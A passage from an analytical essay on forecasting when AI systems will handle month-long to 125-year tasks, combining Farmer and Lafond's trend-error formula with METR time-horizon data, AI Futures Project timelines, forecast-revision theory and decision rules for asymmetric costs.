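$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where $K$ is the standard deviation of the annual shocks. The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which takes the projection further off course every year. A longer record reduces the error in the growth rate but does nothing about future shocks.

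Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five annual changes, projected the cost up to 20 years ahead and compared the projection with the actual cost. After they adjusted the errors for lead time and each technology's volatility, a single distribution fit them well. The technologies that improved fastest also tended to be the most volatile.

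The test probably makes trends look a little too dependable. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting costs in the 1960s could not have known to leave out nuclear power.

METR's record covers a little over seven years. The table shows how much such a short record widens the 80% interval around a projection, assuming $K$ is one doubling a year. Each figure is the distance, in doublings, that the interval extends on each side of the projection.

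| Lead time | Growth rate known exactly | Seven-year record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 2.3 | 28% |
| 4 years | 2.6 | 3.6 | 41% |
| 7 years | 3.4 | 5.4 | 59% |
| 10 years | 4.1 | 7.1 | 75% |

Testing more models each year would improve the estimate of $K$ but not of the growth rate, which in this method depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. If forecasters use only the data since growth sped up in 2024, they have three years instead of seven, and the standard deviation four years ahead is about 22% larger. They have to weigh that against the risk of averaging in an outdated growth rate if they use all seven.

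Setting $K$ at one doubling a year is a judgement that falls between two estimates. METR's time horizon grew by about 1.6 doublings a year before 2024 and about 3.3 a year in early 2026, which suggests a $K$ of roughly 0.8. Farmer and Lafond's curve relating volatility to speed of improvement gives 1.2, but only if it is extended to a trend much faster than any they studied.

The ends of the 80% range are the dates $\tau$, in years from November 2026, that solve

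$$3\tau \mp \sqrt{1^2 + 1.44^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{7}\right)} = 2.06.$$

Here $3\tau$ is the expected number of doublings, the 1 under the root is the possible error in the starting value, and 1.44 is the multiplier for an 80% interval estimated from seven annual changes. The plus sign gives 3 months and the minus sign gives 17 months, so the range is February 2027 to April 2028.

This range should be wider if fast years tend to follow fast years, and Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that they do. A moderate tendency of this kind ($\theta = 0.5$ in their extended formula) widens the interval four years ahead by about a quarter.

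### A break in the trend

Dupree and West's 1972 energy projection assumed almost three times the growth that occurred. As a stress test, suppose AI forecasters are making the same mistake and the doubling time is about to lengthen to 12 months. An equal proportional change in the other direction would shorten it to 40 days. The table adds each source of error to the date for month-long tasks.

| Errors included | Earliest | Latest | Width |
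|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | March 2027 | November 2027 | 8 months |
| Starting value, growth rate and annual shocks | February 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| Starting value and a threefold break | January 2027 | December 2029 | 35 months |

The slowdown widens the range most by far, moving the latest date by 20 months, while the speed-up moves the earliest by less than two. The date is only eight months away, so faster growth can bring it forward by at most eight months, but slower growth can delay it indefinitely.

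This may count breaks twice, since some of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data had structural breaks and the formula still described the errors well. But AI increasingly helps to improve itself, which those technologies did not do. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up threefold, the same size of change as in the stress test, although the recent doubling time already includes some of that acceleration. A slowdown in spending could have an equally large effect in the other direction.

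### Is the threshold the right one?

A 167-hour horizon would not necessarily mean that advanced AI has arrived. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long jobs involve working with other people. None of the tasks includes a conversation with a manager, so even a three-year horizon wouldn't show whether a model could do three years of work alone or would need regular feedback.

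The next table shows how the date changes with the threshold. A working year is 2,000 hours. The threshold in the third row is month-long work inside AI companies. This row assumes that the 33-fold gap Naam estimated for OpenAI at 80% success also applies at 50% and stays constant. The last row uses 125 years, which *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives as a possible threshold for fully automated programming.

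| Threshold | Doublings from 40 hours | 4 months each | 7 months each | 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 | December 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 | July 2032 |
| One month, companies' own work | 7.1 | April 2029 | January 2031 | December 2033 |
| 125 years | 12.6 | February 2031 | March 2034 | June 2039 |

Even if the four-month doubling time holds exactly, the choice of threshold moves the date by three and a half years. A change in the growth rate also matters more for the most distant threshold, because it has longer to take effect. If the doubling time tripled, AI would reach month-long tasks 16 months later and 125-year tasks more than eight years later.

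The date also depends on the required success rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that raising the requirement for month-long tasks from 50% to 80% delays the date by 25 months if the doubling time is constant. This figure is disputed. For the newest model in the data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post put the 80% horizon at about 5 minutes, while METR put it at 42 minutes. Another statistician, who works with METR, got about twice METR's figures for recent models.

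A stress test has no probability attached, so turning it into an 80% range requires a judgement about how likely its scenarios are. For the 125-year threshold, the starting value, the growth rate and annual shocks together give a range from January 2030 to September 2032. If a threefold slowdown and a threefold speed-up each have a 5% chance, the range is roughly October 2029 to April 2033. If each has a 15% chance, it runs from spring 2028 to about 2037 or 2038. The range widens so much because an 80% interval leaves out only 10% at each end, so its ends fall within the speed-up and slowdown scenarios once each is more likely than that.

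The wider range seems easier to defend. METR's seven-year record already contains one apparent break, in which growth roughly doubled, and the 125-year threshold is more than four years away. A threefold break would be larger, so a 15% chance in each direction may be too high, but 5% looks low for a technology whose growth depends on both heavy investment and its own contribution to research. A range several years to a decade wide is therefore reasonable for a threshold this far away.

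### How published ranges compare

In early 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gave 95% intervals for when AI models' time horizon would reach one month, under different assumptions about growth. The interval was March 2028 to May 2029 for a constant doubling time and March 2027 to October 2028 for a quadratic curve. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one month in July 2027, eight months before the constant-doubling interval begins. By the post's own account, all its intervals are too narrow because they treat uncertain human task times as exact.

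The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects when effective compute will reach the level needed for that milestone, allowing for AI's growing contribution to research. The original version calculated that level from METR's time horizon.

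One parameter in that calculation, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. It causes the spread from 2028 to 2050 that METR noted.

As a simplified example, suppose that the next doubling takes four months and the threshold is a time horizon of 125 years, which is 12.6 doublings away. If every doubling takes the same time, the date is February 2031. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is spring 2029, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months ($4/0.1$). If each takes 10% longer, the date is August 2034. Changes of 10% per doubling are hard to detect in noisy data, but the dates for the shortening and lengthening cases are more than five years apart.

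In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, partly because its researchers disagreed about this parameter. Its preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes coding $u$ times as fast, the method assumes that $u - 1$ grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently doubled coding speed, that $u - 1$ doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive at a 20-fold speed-up. So $u - 1$ has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

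$$\log_2(19) \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

until May 2028.

The threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. Requiring a 32-fold speed-up instead of a 20-fold one adds less than four months. The starting speed-up matters more. Kokotajlo considered 1.04, a figure from one of METR's studies, roughly the lower bound. Using it would move the date to spring 2030, while using the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported would move it to September 2027. The new method therefore replaces uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the starting speed-up, which programmers have been bad at judging.

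The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. They acknowledged that this could have biased them, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

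Methods can also agree because they share an error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared projections based on time with ones based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging two such projections hardly narrows the range.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters used their own judgement to widen the model's range. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after 2034. Eli Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for unknown limitations of the model.

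Three months later, Lifland and colleagues were surprised in the other direction when they estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large in November less than a 4% chance. One miss doesn't prove the model was overconfident, since 4% events do happen and METR's own estimate was uncertain. But the evidence moved the forecasters towards earlier dates, although they had widened their range mainly towards later ones.

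They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimated speed-up. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from a small and unusual fraction of the simulated futures, and the model that produced them had failed to predict the speed-up. The group did not settle on an explanation for that failure.

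### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Its subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", implies that an earlier revision had moved the dates later. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the November revision followed METR's report.

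Some of these changes may have occurred because the forecasters are now answering a different question. Until August, they disagreed about whether their dates took into account government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns. They now all leave these out.

Expert estimates have shifted too. AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of a general AI system moved from around the middle of the century in 2021 to the early 2030s by 2024.

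The 2023 survey also shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. Surveys like this are better evidence of whether opinion is changing than of when machines will have these abilities.

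### Should forecasters be able to predict their own revisions?

A forecaster who expects next year's update to move a date two years earlier should move it now, because the forecaster already has the information behind the change. Revisions to forecasts that use all available information should therefore average out to zero.

Good forecasts don't have to be revised equally often in each direction. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and thinks there is a three-in-four chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 60%. Otherwise the probability has to fall to 20%, because the possible revised probabilities must average to today's 50% ($0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 20 = 50$). Several small moves towards earlier dates can be consistent with good forecasting if a large move the other way was possible.

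The average date should also move later whenever a year passes without advanced AI. Suppose a forecaster gives each year from 2027 to 2036 a 10% chance of being the year advanced AI arrives, so the average is 2031.5. If 2027 passes without advanced AI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the average of the remaining nine years is 2032. This makes a long run of moves towards earlier dates more surprising.

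In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed testing forecasts by checking whether past revisions predict the next one. Forecasters who usually revise in the same direction as last time are probably giving too little weight to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all moved its dates earlier. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way one time in four, so this is weak evidence of a problem. The pattern is more striking if we include revisions from surveys, Metaculus and Cotra, but all of them reflect the same rapid progress.

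Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This supports the view that most forecasters reacted too slowly, though the comparison covers only one period, in which progress was unusually fast.

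If forecasters do underreact, they should make larger revisions when important evidence arrives, whether it points to earlier or later dates. A run of revisions towards earlier dates is also a good reason to extend the early end of a range, even if the median doesn't change.

New data can widen the range. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but that it could easily increase it. If progress slows, the likely dates spread over more years, partly because the group expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly later on.

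### Decisions when one kind of error costs more

People sometimes treat a wide range as a reason to wait for better evidence. Whether waiting is sensible depends on how the harm from being ready too late compares with the harm from being ready too early.

Suppose that each year of being unprepared after advanced AI arrives costs $a$, and each year of being ready before it arrives costs $b$. If $F(d)$ is the probability that advanced AI arrives by date $d$, the expected cost is lowest when

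$$F(d) = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If being a year late does as much harm as being a year early, the best date is the median. If being late does nine times as much harm, the best date is the one by which AI has a 10% chance of having arrived. If being early does nine times as much harm, it is the one by which that chance is 90%.

Suppose a government wants emergency powers in place before AI can do 125-year tasks, and a utility wants to build a power station for the demand such AI would create. For the government, being late is nine times as bad as being early, and for the utility the reverse is true. Without breaks in the trend, the government should be ready by January 2030 and the utility by September 2032. With a 15% chance of a threefold break in each direction, the government's date moves to spring 2028 and the utility's to about 2037 or 2038, though the median hardly changes. More uncertainty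 is therefore a reason for the government to act sooner and for the utility to wait or build in stages.

The formula assumes that losses rise steadily with delay. For irreversible harm, being a week late may be as bad as being a year late. In that case, the government should compare the cost of preparing a year sooner with the chance that AI arrives in that year multiplied by the loss. If being ready costs $1 billion a year and being unprepared would cost $100 billion, it is worth being ready in any year when the chance of arrival is above 1%. On the wider range, that could include years well before the median.

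Forecasters should not adjust the date itself for these consequences. A forecaster who moves the median two years earlier because late preparation is dangerous helps the government but misleads the utility, and anyone who makes their own adjustment will correct for the same danger twice. Publishing the whole distribution lets each user choose a date that fits the consequences they face.
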